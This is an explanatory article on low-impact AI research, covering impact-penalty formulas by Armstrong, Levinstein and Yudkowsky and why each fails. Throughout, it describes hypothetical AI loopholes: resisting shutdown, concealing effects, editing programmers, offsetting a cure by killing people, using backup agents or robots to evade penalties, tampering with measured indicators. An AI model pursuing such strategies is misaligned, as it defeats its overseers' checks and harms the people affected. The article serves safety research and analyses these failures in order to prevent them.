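# Low-impact AI and the difficulty of turning everyday safety concepts into formal objectives

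## What a low-impact AI would be

A low-impact AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that carries out the task its users set and otherwise leaves the world much as it would have been. The idea comes from AI safety research, and it matters most for systems that can plan and act far better than the people instructing them. In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) start from a task they credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a particular plate, and do nothing else. Growing such strawberries is beyond current technology, but the low-impact problem is getting the AI to do nothing else.

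Most people understand the phrase "low-impact AI" without explanation. Such a machine may use some electricity and warm the room slightly, but it may not take over a continent's laboratories to check its work. Researchers have found it much harder to express this understanding as a formal objective that keeps its meaning when a powerful machine maximises it.

### Objectives and optimisers

An objective is a rule for scoring outcomes. It is usually written as a utility function, which assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An optimiser is a system that searches for the action or plan that scores highest on some objective. Since plans rarely have certain results, the optimiser ranks them by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability. No real machine can check every plan, so it chooses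 the best one it finds. A more powerful optimiser predicts outcomes better and searches more widely.

In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, Soares (2017) uses the sorcerer's apprentice from Disney's *Fantasia* to illustrate the problem. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose he does this by writing a program in which a full cauldron scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and the broom looks for actions with a high expected score. The goal seems modest, because the score can't exceed 1 and filling a second cauldron wouldn't raise it.

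Soares finds two faults in the broom's objective. It omits nearly everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. The less obvious fault is that the broom maximises its *expected* score, and it can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. If it puts the probability at 99.9% and has resources to spare, it can raise its expected score by using them to make a full cauldron slightly more likely. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so the broom fetches more water. A ceiling on the score does not stop this, because the probability can always rise a little closer to 1 and the objective doesn't penalise extra effort.

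*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives three more examples, in which an AI is asked to make paperclips, filter the spam in an account, or cure a person's cancer. A weak AI would pursue each goal roughly as intended, because improving a factory or sorting messages is the best it can do. A very powerful AI could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. These plans satisfy the goals as written, and an AI able to find and carry them out may well rank them first.

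Soares takes a general explanation for this from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When an objective depends on only some of the variables that describe the world, an optimiser will often push the remaining ones to extreme values. Because those variables don't affect the objective, even a tiny gain on the ones that do outweighs any amount of disruption to the rest.

Asking an AI to optimise less does not necessarily rule out extreme plans. A satisficer accepts any plan above some threshold of "good enough", so one with a threshold of 0.9 also accepts the extreme plans that score 0.99. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong (2012) calls satisficing the most obvious route to a safe, limited AI but considers it unlikely to work.

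### What low impact is supposed to buy

The direct remedy is to add the missing terms to the objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses a robot that knocks over a vase in its way while moving a box across a room. Its designer can subtract points for broken vases, but must then also consider the electrical socket the robot might short out, the walls it might damage, and other harms on a list that nobody can finish. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the same list growing as the AI becomes more powerful: don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, don't reduce people's happiness or their sense of being free.

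A low-impact AI is meant to avoid harmful side effects without its designer having to list them all in advance. A side effect is a change that an agent causes and that its task did not call for. If the objective discourages side effects in general, the designer need not foresee each harmful one. A badly specified goal would also become tolerable. For example, Armstrong and Levinstein say that a low-impact AI with the naive paperclip goal would manufacture a few more paperclips and take no other disruptive action.

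Amodei and colleagues add two reasons for optimism. First, people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a change that nobody asked for is more likely to hurt than to help. Second, very different jobs can have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, for example. A good solution might therefore carry over from one task to another, unlike a list of prohibitions written for one robot. Yudkowsky described a further hope in the discussion attached to his article *Low impact*. If the concept has an understandable core, people who know that core have less reason to fear that a trained system has learned a peculiar version that fails in an unfamiliar situation.

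In the 2012 post, Armstrong explains the appeal of reduced impact using a chess computer. A person playing against it cannot predict its moves but can predict that they will lose, because the computer's goal is the most informative fact about how the game will end. An unrestrained superintelligent AI's goal would likewise be the most informative fact about the future of the whole world, but a reduced-impact AI's goal would hardly matter. Armstrong thought this would give people time to correct errors and improve their security.

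Correcting errors also requires a machine that lets people correct it. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers without resisting or manipulating them. An ordinary optimiser is not corrigible. Soares points out that switching off the broom lowers the expected score, so a sufficiently good search will find ways to prevent the shutdown. Like low impact, corrigibility is easy to describe but has proved hard to formalise.

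Proponents of low-impact AI admit that limiting every effect would also limit the good ones. People want an AI's *harmful* effects to be small, but they would welcome a large reduction in cancer. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as a stand-in for harm to others, and note that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Armstrong and Levinstein choose low impact because they think designers cannot define the bad effects ahead of time, and they devote about half of their paper to letting selected good effects back in. This drawback matters less for the more modest uses in *four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, which include insurance against mistakes in an objective that is already roughly right, a precaution during tests of a possibly dangerous system, and a limit on early AIs with narrow jobs.

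### Where the idea came from

Armstrong published his 2012 proposals as a request for help with the mathematics. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* followed in February 2013 and mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea "domesticity". In *Reduced impact AI*, from November 2013, governments want an AI's help to vaporise an approaching comet without having to trust it with anything else. Armstrong's paper with Levinstein, dated 2015, gathered this material. He announced it to readers of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, in a May 2017 link post titled *Paper on reduced impact ideas*.

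Two other treatments had appeared by then, both in 2016. Yudkowsky was writing for Arbital, a reference site, about AIs that carry out limited tasks for their users instead of pursuing long-term plans of their own. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks for a machine that can paint all cars pink without turning everything else within its reach into pink cars. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above human level.) Arbital's companion article, *Low impact*, mostly lists ways in which a penalty on impact could go wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, followed in June. It introduced the problem to mainstream machine learning as "avoiding negative side effects", used an ordinary office robot as its example instead of a superintelligence, and suggested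 starting with experiments in toy environments full of vases.

### The general form

Most of the proposals fit a single equation, which Armstrong and Levinstein write as

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, for example 1 for a full cauldron. R is the impact measure, which quantifies how much the AI's action changes the world. The weight μ (mu) sets how much impact matters relative to the task. The product μR is the impact penalty, and the AI chooses the plan with the highest U.

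Armstrong and Levinstein want the task score u to have an upper bound that the AI can come close to without much difficulty, while the penalty R has no bound. If the AI earned a point for every paperclip with no limit, enough paperclips would outweigh any penalty. The bounded paperclip-maker in Armstrong's 2012 post stops earning points after a thousand paperclips. Suppose instead that u runs from 0 to 1 and that the AI can always do nothing, at no penalty. Then doing nothing always beats a plan with a penalty above 1, because even a perfect task score would leave that plan's total below zero.

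R also needs a baseline, a state of affairs to compare the world with. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. Amodei and colleagues observe a problem with using the world as it stood at the start, which may look simpler. An agent penalized for every departure from that state has a reason to resist changes caused by nature and other people as well as its own.

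The designer therefore has to choose the baseline, the way of measuring distance from it, and the weight. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses each in turn. (A regulariser is a term that designers add to a machine-learning objective to discourage extreme solutions.) Naiff and Goel would add the AI's model of the world to the list. The AI has to calculate R for plans it has not yet carried out, so the penalty can only reflect consequences it can predict.

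### An invented example

This example uses Yudkowsky's task of painting all cars pink. The AI has three plans. It can do nothing. It can spray the cars with ordinary pink paint, which misses a few in locked garages. Or it can release a paint made of microscopic machines that copy themselves until they have covered every car, and then keep copying themselves.

| Plan | u | R | U at μ = 0.0005 | U at μ = 1 | U at μ = 10 |
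|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary pink paint | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.94995 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Self-replicating pink paint | 1 | 50 | 0.975 | −49 | −499 |

When μ is 1, the penalty works as intended, and ordinary paint scores well above the other options. When μ is 10, the penalty for even ordinary paint exceeds its benefit, so the AI does nothing. When μ is 0.0005, the penalty is too small to stop the AI from releasing the machines for the sake of the cars in the garages.

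Ordinary paint beats doing nothing when 0.95 − 0.1μ is greater than 0, so μ must be below 9.5. It beats the self-replicating paint when 0.95 − 0.1μ is greater than 1 − 50μ, so μ must be above roughly 0.001. The top of that range is more than nine thousand times the bottom, so a designer could easily find a value that works. They could start with an enormous μ and lower it slowly until the AI did something, and the AI would first choose the ordinary spray gun.

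Armstrong and Levinstein consider this procedure and do not trust it. They write that the designer might spend a million steps in the region where the AI does nothing, then pass over the safe region into the dangerous one with the next step. This happens if we change the second column of numbers so that R is 10 for ordinary paint and 10.5 for the self-replicating kind. Ordinary paint now beats doing nothing only if μ is below 0.095, and beats the machines only if μ is above 0.1. No value satisfies both conditions. As the designer turns μ down, the AI sits idle until μ reaches about 0.095 and then releases the machines.

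A formula could plausibly rate ordinary paint so high, because a billion owners would find their cars pink and most of them would do something about it. Armstrong and Levinstein regard this as the central failure of tuning μ. Even the news that an AI had acted might spread and affect economic policy or later AI development. In that case, every useful plan has a large impact, and the AI must choose between having a large impact and doing nothing. A cruder formula errs in the opposite direction. If R counted only how many cars had changed colour, the two paints would get almost the same R, and the self-replicating kind would score better than the ordinary one at practically any μ low enough for the AI to act at all.

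The reassuring result in the table depends on the numbers 0.1 and 50, which came from a person who already knew that runaway machines matter much more than startled motorists. That ranking does not come from physics, since, as Armstrong and Levinstein note, everything an AI does or refrains from doing changes the whole future at the level of particles, and people want it only to have no *important* impact. Researchers disagree about whether a formula can identify the important changes without information about what people care about. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has designed impact measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible.

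## The first formulas for low impact and how they fail

An AI that tried to affect as few particles as possible would score all its options the same, because every act alters the whole future at the level of particles. Yudkowsky's *Low impact* gives the example of twitching a thumb, which sends out faint gravitational ripples that eventually push atoms on the far side of the galaxy.

Small causes can also have noticeable effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, changes his vote, and a different candidate wins. They don't want to call that breakfast high-impact, because any number of trifles could have tipped such a close result. Instead they measure impact by what the AI could have predicted beforehand. Nobody could have predicted the effect of the apricots,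 so serving them would not have changed anyone's estimate that morning of either candidate's chances.

To make such predictions comparable, Armstrong and Levinstein send the AI's activation signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. They write X for the signal arriving and ¬X ("not X") for the gas blocking it. P(A|X) is the probability of some future event A if the AI starts, and P(A|¬X) is its probability if the AI stays off. The AI has a low impact if the two sets of probabilities are similar. Armstrong and Levinstein also seal the AI in a box so that people outside can't tell whether it is running. Otherwise the news that it had started would make the two futures differ, whatever the AI did.

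### Billions of variables

Comparing complete descriptions of the world fails immediately. Each description either contains a running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero under either X or ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore coarse-grain the world, which means sorting possible worlds into cells and treating all the worlds in one cell as equivalent. They would define the cells using millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell V if all these variables have the same values. The impact measure is

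R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all the cells. In words, R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one cell.

The variables need not matter in themselves. The hope is that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the measure has to catch the AI before it starts making sweeping changes, because an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to whatever values it liked. Armstrong had admitted a similar weakness in his 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*. An AI might take over the cosmos while keeping every country's GDP about the same. More plausibly, it might interfere with how the GDP figures reached it.

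The formula can also give a drastic change a lower score than a mild one, as the following example (not in the paper) shows. Suppose the future is equally likely to land in any of N cells without the AI, and in any of N entirely different cells with it. Each of these cells has probability 1/N in one case and zero in the other, so R is only 1/N. If N is a million, R is 0.000001. A much milder plan that made one cell a percentage point more likely and barely changed the other probabilities would have an R of 0.01, which is ten thousand times as high.

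Extra variables make this worse. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables and easily exceeds the number of particles in the reachable universe. They expect this to leave the AI fewer loopholes, but it also lets the probability spread more thinly, which lowers the maximum. The formula still detects an AI that steers the world into one cell, because that cell's probability rises towards 1, but it misses an AI that transforms the world unpredictably or chooses at random among a million transformed worlds.

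Adding up the differences fixes this. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)| over all the cells. In the example, N cells each lose 1/N and N others each gain 1/N, so the sum is 2 and the distance is 1, its highest possible value. The 2012 post added up the differences, and Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of their maximum could work too. However, neither the maximum nor the total variation distance can exceed 1, although their general scheme calls for a penalty with no upper limit. Once the two futures are completely different, further destruction does not increase the AI's penalty.

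Naiff and Goel restate the proposal to compare the values of the variables instead of the probabilities of cells. Their R is the expected size of the largest deviation in any variable. This avoids the 1/N problem, but the designer must now decide how large a change in brightness at the South Pole counts the same as a one-point change on the Shanghai exchange.

### How much it matters that the AI is on

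A different approach is to ask how much a person would learn from hearing that the AI was on. If it is about to remake the world, this is the most important news there is. If it is about to make a few paperclips, the news should matter no more than many other facts. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula is

R = max |E(u′|S, X) − E(u′|S, ¬X)|

Here u′ is any utility function from a large set, S is any collection of other facts about the world, and E is the expected value. One utility function might count living elephants and another might count unread books. The AI has a low impact if learning that it is on would barely change the expected value of any of these functions, whatever facts S contains.

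The result depends heavily on which functions are in the set. With too few, the AI can do damage that affects none of them, but if there are too many, one will probably assign enormous value to something trivial, such as the exact number of pink cars, and R will be large for every useful plan. The functions also need a common scale, because multiplying one by a thousand multiplies its contribution to R by a thousand without changing the preferences it represents. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could select functions likely to include the ones people actually have, which would make the definition depend on human preferences. Later measures based on attainable utility also use a large set of goals, but they track how well the agent itself could achieve each one.

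Armstrong's 2012 post has a more unusual version. Suppose a complicated combination of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. That fact matters less than the name of the next US president if nobody builds a powerful AI this year, but it matters more if an AI is planning to take over. Armstrong proposed penalising an AI for changing the relative importance of facts in this way. He thought the measure might be very powerful, but he had no clear way to calculate importance.

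### Undetectability

Suppose that somebody lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record whatsoever. If nobody today could tell from the surviving evidence whether this person existed, Armstrong and Levinstein say, the person probably had very little impact. They apply the same test to the AI:

R = E′(|P(g|X, b) − P(g|¬X, b)|)

Here g is a possible state of part of the world at some later time, perhaps after fifty years, and b is what was known before the AI started. P gives the probabilities that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would assign, and E′ is the AI's estimate of what that reasoner would conclude. R is zero for an undetectable AI.

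An ideal reasoner with all the data from fifty years later might always detect the AI, however careful it had been. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ask how much of the data the reasoner would need. They define R as the smallest proportion ρ (rho) of the data for which a random sample should be more than ten times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other. R would be tiny for an AI that had rebuilt the planet and close to 1 for a discreet one.

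As printed, this formula gives a more discreet AI a larger R. The AI maximises u − μR, so it would score higher by being conspicuous. Subtracting μ(1 − ρ) instead would correct the sign.

Even with that correction, an undetectable effect could still be harmful. If someone had murdered the forgotten Londoner, the crime might be just as undetectable today. The measure also gives the AI a reason to conceal its effects instead of avoiding them. *Low impact* mentions an AI that obscures people's vision so they can't notice their cars are pink, and one that edits their brains so they don't notice other changes.

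### Comparing whole distributions

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider comparing the two distributions without examining what any particular world contains. An ordinary future is very uncertain, so its probability is spread over many outcomes. A powerful AI with a goal would concentrate the probability on outcomes that suit the goal. A designer could penalise the AI for differences between the distributions in their averages, variances or number of peaks.

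This comparison ignores nearly everything people care about, because a coin toss between two pleasant futures has the same shape as one between two dreadful ones. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the AI might produce a distribution that looks right formally but consists of worlds optimised for its own goal.

The standard way to compare two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, fails for a different reason. For distributions P and Q it is

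D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w. Let P be the distribution with the AI off and Q the distribution with it on. A world in which the gas blocked the signal has a positive probability under P. Its probability under Q is zero, because Q assumes that the signal got through. The fraction therefore has a zero underneath, and the divergence is infinite. This happens even if the AI sits idle after it starts, so every plan gets an infinite penalty and the AI has no basis for choosing between them.

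Armstrong and Levinstein suggest trying bounded alternatives from a family called Bregman divergences, but do not settle whether these would work. A bound alone is not enough. The total variation distance is bounded, but computed over complete worlds it would equal 1 for every plan, because no world is possible under both X and ¬X. The designer would still have to group the worlds into cells.

In the 2012 post, Armstrong tried to avoid the problem by measuring how much extra information is needed to describe the future with the AI, given a description of the future without it. But the shortest description might just be the AI's source code and the statement that it is on. A short program can transform the world, so Armstrong would have had to rule out such descriptions.

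### Getting useful work out

A working impact measure must still let the AI accomplish something. If the measure gives good and bad plans the same penalty, lowering the weight μ until the AI acts doesn't make it favor the good ones. Suppose that R is 50 for both paints in the pink-car example. Ordinary paint then scores 0.95 − 50μ and self-replicating paint scores 1 − 50μ, so the self-replicating paint is ahead by 0.05 at every value of μ. The AI does nothing when μ is above 0.02 and uses the self-replicating paint when μ is below 0.02.

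Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to permit the wanted impact specifically. One is to exempt the AI's output. If the AI sends a message O, the coarse-graining formula becomes

R = max |P(V|X, O) − P(V|¬X, O)|

This compares only futures in which the same message, O, went out. If the AI is off, a separate device sends a random message, so that O has some chance of appearing without the AI. The penalty no longer counts anything that follows from the message, because it follows in both cases, but it still counts other kinds of influence, such as the AI expanding beyond its box. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message can still be very dangerous. If it contained plans for a harmful machine and the users built the machine, the penalty would not count the harm.

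Armstrong and Levinstein can narrow the exemption when the users can recognise success. In their example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device makes the choice if the AI is off. Later, the users announce whether the chosen stock outperformed all the others. R compares only futures in which they announce that it did, which would happen one time in a thousand with a random choice. The world in which the AI gave good advice must therefore resemble one in which the users were lucky. They call the AI a "probability pump" because it raises the chance of something that could have happened anyway. This works better for choosing from a list than for requesting a cancer cure, because a random message would almost never contain one.

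Their most ingenious proposal, which Armstrong had described earlier in a 2015 post, *High impact from low impact*, uses two AIs. In the example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people have a laser that could stop it. A single low-impact AI would not help to aim the laser, since saving the planet is a large impact. So one AI supplies the x-coordinate and another supplies the y-coordinate, and each calculates its impact as if the other were off. The laser would then miss, so each AI can give its correct coordinate without changing much by its own calculation. Because both are in fact on, the laser hits the asteroid.

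Readers of the post pointed out that Alice considers only worlds in which the asteroid strikes, so it can ignore any harm that the strike would prevent. One reader imagined an AI running a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, and selling only to people who wouldn't want their money back before the asteroid arrived. When Armstrong shared the later paper, Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that if people have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a system that only solves mathematical problems could do the job. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, she warned, its "correct" coordinate might influence the world through some mechanism they hadn't intended.

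*High impact from low impact continued* describes what Armstrong called a critical flaw in the scheme. Instead of giving the coordinate directly, Alice could build a robot that gives it if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Alice's objective doesn't restrict what the robot does when Bob is on, and Bob will almost certainly be on. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the scheme doesn't work for robots that can see each other. Each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move, and its behaviour would become undefined.

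### The "grue" problem

To make the scheme work for robots, Armstrong and Levinstein consider having each AI learn a general concept of low impact from the cases where its partner is off. The concept might include "don't take over the world" and "don't fill the universe with self-replicating probes". The AI would then build a robot that followed the same concept when the partner was on.

Another concept also fits those cases, one in which nothing happens if the partner is off and a nuclear war starts if the partner is on. This concept permits the same behaviour as ordinary low impact while the partner is off. The two differ only when the partner is on, which is the situation the robot will face.

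Armstrong and Levinstein compare this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, such as 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits both the generalisation that all emeralds are green and the generalisation that all emeralds are grue. But an emerald first examined in 2051 will be green if the first generalisation is true and blue if the second is.

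Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on the words people start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise", so for them the definition of "green" would need a date. The nuclear-war concept also looks artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to distinguish such concepts from natural ones.

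In *The president didn't die*, one of several attempts, Armstrong tries to extend an AI's good behaviour from a world in which a president dies to one in which the president lives. Forbidding the AI to take the death into account doesn't help, because it can use something closely connected with the death, such as news reports. Even a rule that is safe in both worlds may be equivalent to an unsafe rule in the world where the president dies. "Launch a coup if the vice president ever becomes president" and "launch a coup on the 2nd of April" have the same effect if the president dies and the vice president takes over that day. If the president lives, the date-based rule still leads to a coup.

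*Presidents asteroids natural categories and reduced impact* would let the AI define its values only in terms of natural categories. "Nuclear war" would qualify, but "either nuclear war or the partner being on, and not both" would not. Armstrong also requires that switching on the partner change the probability of each combination of these categories by no more than a factor of 100. A reader replied that a hundredfold increase in the chance of nuclear war was not safe. Armstrong then suggested a factor of 2, with an exception for deflecting the asteroid. He was not sure the whole idea was sound. In 2022 he was still working on how an AI should extend its concepts to new situations, a problem he discussed on AXRP as "concept extrapolation".

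### The failures catalogued on Arbital

Yudkowsky's *Low impact* gives the designer a better starting point than any of these formulas. He supposes that someone has found a sensible distance between outcomes that works in every model of the world the AI might use, whether the model contains atoms, quarks or quantum fields. The penalty for a policy π is the expected distance between its outcome o and the outcome of a policy π₀ of doing nothing:

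R = E‖(o|π₀) − (o|π)‖

He then asks what a powerful AI might do if told to cure cancer while keeping this number as low as possible. Several of the failures he lists would occur even with such a distance, and others arise in cruder measures.

A penalty saturates when every action receives the maximum. This would happen if the penalty counted how many things an action affected, since every action affects everything. The AI would then behave as if it had no penalty. Yudkowsky worries especially that this could happen once the AI is too intelligent for people to shut down. During training, the AI might have a simple model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things, so the penalty would appear to work. As it grew more capable, it would learn that all its actions affect everything. A comment in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* proposes that limited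 perception may help, because an agent that can't see air molecules won't count their movements. That protection would weaken as the agent's senses and models improved.

Even a penalty that measures the size of each effect can fail in chaotic systems such as the weather, where tiny differences soon grow into large ones. If the AI's smallest movement will eventually rearrange the whole atmosphere, the AI incurs no extra penalty for deliberately creating a hurricane or destroying a target with lightning. Armstrong proposed counting only foreseeable effects, which would penalize the deliberate lightning strike but not an accidental hurricane. Yudkowsky is uneasy about that solution because it might also allow an AI to release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt.

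Offsetting means cancelling the wanted consequences of a task to reduce measured impact. An AI that cures cancer lowers the world's death rate, which is a large change from the baseline. It could reduce its penalty by killing enough people to restore the old rate. The designer might then exempt everything that follows from completing the task. But if the AI paints the cars with self-replicating machines, their continued spread also follows from completing the task, so it would be exempt too.

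Yudkowsky considers exempting only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. For example, the owner would notice after most ways of painting a car pink, but few ways would lead to runaway machines. He doubts that this rule draws the right distinction. If people ask an AI to shut down a nuclear power plant, they want it to work hard to prevent a release of radioactivity, not to produce consequences of typical size.

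An AI can also reduce its penalty by freezing the world in place. Yudkowsky describes one AI that edits its programmers so they do exactly what they would have done if it had stayed inactive, and another that spreads across galaxies to hold everything near its expected state. He had raised a similar objection in the discussion of Armstrong's 2012 post, predicting that the AI would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects. Another participant replied that the AI would do nothing instead, as long as the drawbacks of using nanotechnology reliably outweighed the value of the task.

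The dispute then turned to whether doing nothing really incurs no penalty. One comment imagined an AI whose "yes" to a mathematical question makes its user sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To undo this change, the AI breaks out and destroys Florida itself, in the way that most resembles a hurricane. The defender of the penalty replied that a sneeze doesn't change the *probability* of a hurricane, because so many other unpredictable events contribute to it. This is a good answer for an AI that cannot trace the effects of a sneeze, but it doesn't cover consequences that the AI can foresee. A later comment gave the example of an answer that proves a theorem, which leads by predictable steps to a new energy technology.

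Near-zero denominators cause the opposite problem to saturation. Yudkowsky recalls a proposed penalty on a whiteboard of the form X/Y, where Y could come very close to zero in some imaginable universe. An AI with this penalty would put all its effort into making extremely unlikely disasters even less likely. For example, a penalty of 10¹⁵ with a probability of one in a trillion adds 1,000 to the expected penalty, which far outweighs a task worth 1. Yudkowsky concludes that a penalty must not grow faster than its probability shrinks. The sampled undetectability measure would break this rule if a designer corrected its sign by using 1/ρ, because ρ is close to zero for a very conspicuous AI.

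The last failure, which Yudkowsky credits to Armstrong, involves a backup agent. Two AIs have the same task, and each will take over the whole job if the other stops. Each calculates that the same work would get done without it, so each finds that its own impact is almost nil, even though their combined impact can be enormous. A single AI could create this situation by building a backup during one task and benefiting from it during the next. If the designer made the AI count the backup's effect on later tasks, the AI would have a reason to reduce its impact across all of them. It might then try to control the weather in advance or influence its programmers to give it less impactful tasks.

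Armstrong and Levinstein recognise the more general danger that several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. They describe this as a patch for one particular problem and say it would be very useful to prove that no others remain.

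## The view that low impact cannot be defined without human preferences

Stuart Armstrong invented or co-invented most of the formulas described above, which were meant to keep the rest of the universe the same while the AI changed one small thing. By 2019 he thought none of them could identify the changes that matter. In a post from that year, *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, he argues that no purely formal definition can do this, because "important" and "small" mean important and small to people. He applies the same criticism to corrigible AIs and to oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions, because those ideas also require someone to sort an AI's possible behaviour into safe and dangerous kinds.

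In 2019, Armstrong thought a simplified version of human preferences would be enough, so the AI would not have to know everything people value. Two years later, he was much less sure how simple that version could be.

### The yellow light

The post opens with an imaginary conversation in which scientists announce a low-impact AI with only four possible outputs. Three outputs turn on a green, a red and a blue light. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the scientists can never remember which.

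Nobody would call the AI low-impact if the fourth output started a war. But Armstrong imagines a utility function that gives an enormous negative score to any outcome in which a yellow light shines in that room during that hour. Under this function, the low-impact choice is to start a nuclear war rather than let the yellow light shine. Armstrong agrees that this utility function is very stupid, but it is a possible one, so an AI that was low-impact for every utility function would have to be low-impact for this one too.

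His second, less artificial example is a utility function that includes everything people value but counts the future for much less than the present. Under this function, any delay would be intolerable because thousands of people suffer and die while the AI waits, so even doing nothing would count as having a terrible impact.

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Every action changes the world irreversibly, and its effects spread outwards at up to the speed of light.
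2. For any action, therefore, some utility function rates the effects as enormous.
3. A definition of low impact must therefore treat some facts about the world as important and others as unimportant, and it must fix how large a change to an important fact still counts as small.
4. Only human preferences can make those choices in the way people intend.

The third step is hard to avoid, even by averaging over all utility functions so that the strange ones count for little. Suppose (this calculation is not Armstrong's) that a random utility function gives every possible outcome its own number, chosen independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Two such numbers differ by 1/3 on average, so the outcome with a nuclear war and the outcome with a yellow light each differ in value from the outcome of doing nothing by an average of 1/3. The average can't distinguish the war from the yellow light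 unless the designer gives some functions more weight.

The usual meaning of "side effect" does not determine which changes should count either, because it covers harmless changes as well as harmful ones, as *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) points out. If a robot breaks a vase and stirs convection currents as it crosses a room, both are side effects. Armstrong criticises a paper that measures impact by preserving vases and penalising irreversible changes. He objects that every change is irreversible, and asks why a robot should preserve the vases and not the currents.

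The fourth step is weaker. The yellow light example shows that the designer has to favour some utility functions, but not that human preferences must guide the choice. The designer could favour simple functions, for example, although that wouldn't help here because "no yellow light in this room for an hour" is simpler than any serious description of a nuclear war. Other proposals are harder to dismiss. Alexander Turner, who designed a measure based on attainable utility, replied that his approach avoids the problem because it doesn't involve working out what matters to people. A reader of the 2019 post objected that programmers routinely get decent results on problems that no method can solve in every case.

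Armstrong reports that people who work on these ideas rarely dispute his formal argument. They think that finding the right formalism is most of the work, and that someone can later add a list of what matters. His intuition, which he says comes mainly from his many failures in this area, is that making the list is much harder than everything else. He says he hopes the others are right.

### The bucket of water

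In August 2019 Armstrong published a thought experiment about reversibility. Many people had suggested measuring impact by how hard it would be to return the world to its earlier state. He describes a robot that can reach its destination by wading through a shallow pool. A bucket stands at the edge of the pool, filled with water that has a slightly different balance of salts. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through and kick the bucket into the pool. The question is whether the robot can undo this.

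Armstrong argues that people call a change reversible when they can get back to a state similar enough that they don't care about the difference. If people only care that the bucket contains roughly the right amount of water, the robot can dip it back into the pool. If someone carefully balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring them will take a lot of difficult work. And if the bucket held the water from the last bath someone's adored husband took before he died, nothing can restore it.

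This example supports the fourth step better than the yellow light does. If one of two identical buckets holds the husband's bathwater, a value-free measure, meant to work without information about what people care about, gives the same score to kicking either. People want the robot to spare the bucket with the bathwater but don't mind what happens to the other. The measure could distinguish the buckets only by using information about the widow's attachment, which is information about preferences.

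A cautious designer might have the robot walk around every bucket. Armstrong rejects this because a robot that avoided everything that could be a large, irreversible loss for *some* utility function would never do anything. That is true of the general rule, but a robot can be careful around buckets without being equally careful around convection currents, though it would sometimes waste a few seconds. Armstrong replies that kicking the bucket, or doing something equivalent, will sometimes be necessary. The example proves that a value-free measure will make mistakes by human standards, but it leaves open whether any of them would be catastrophic.

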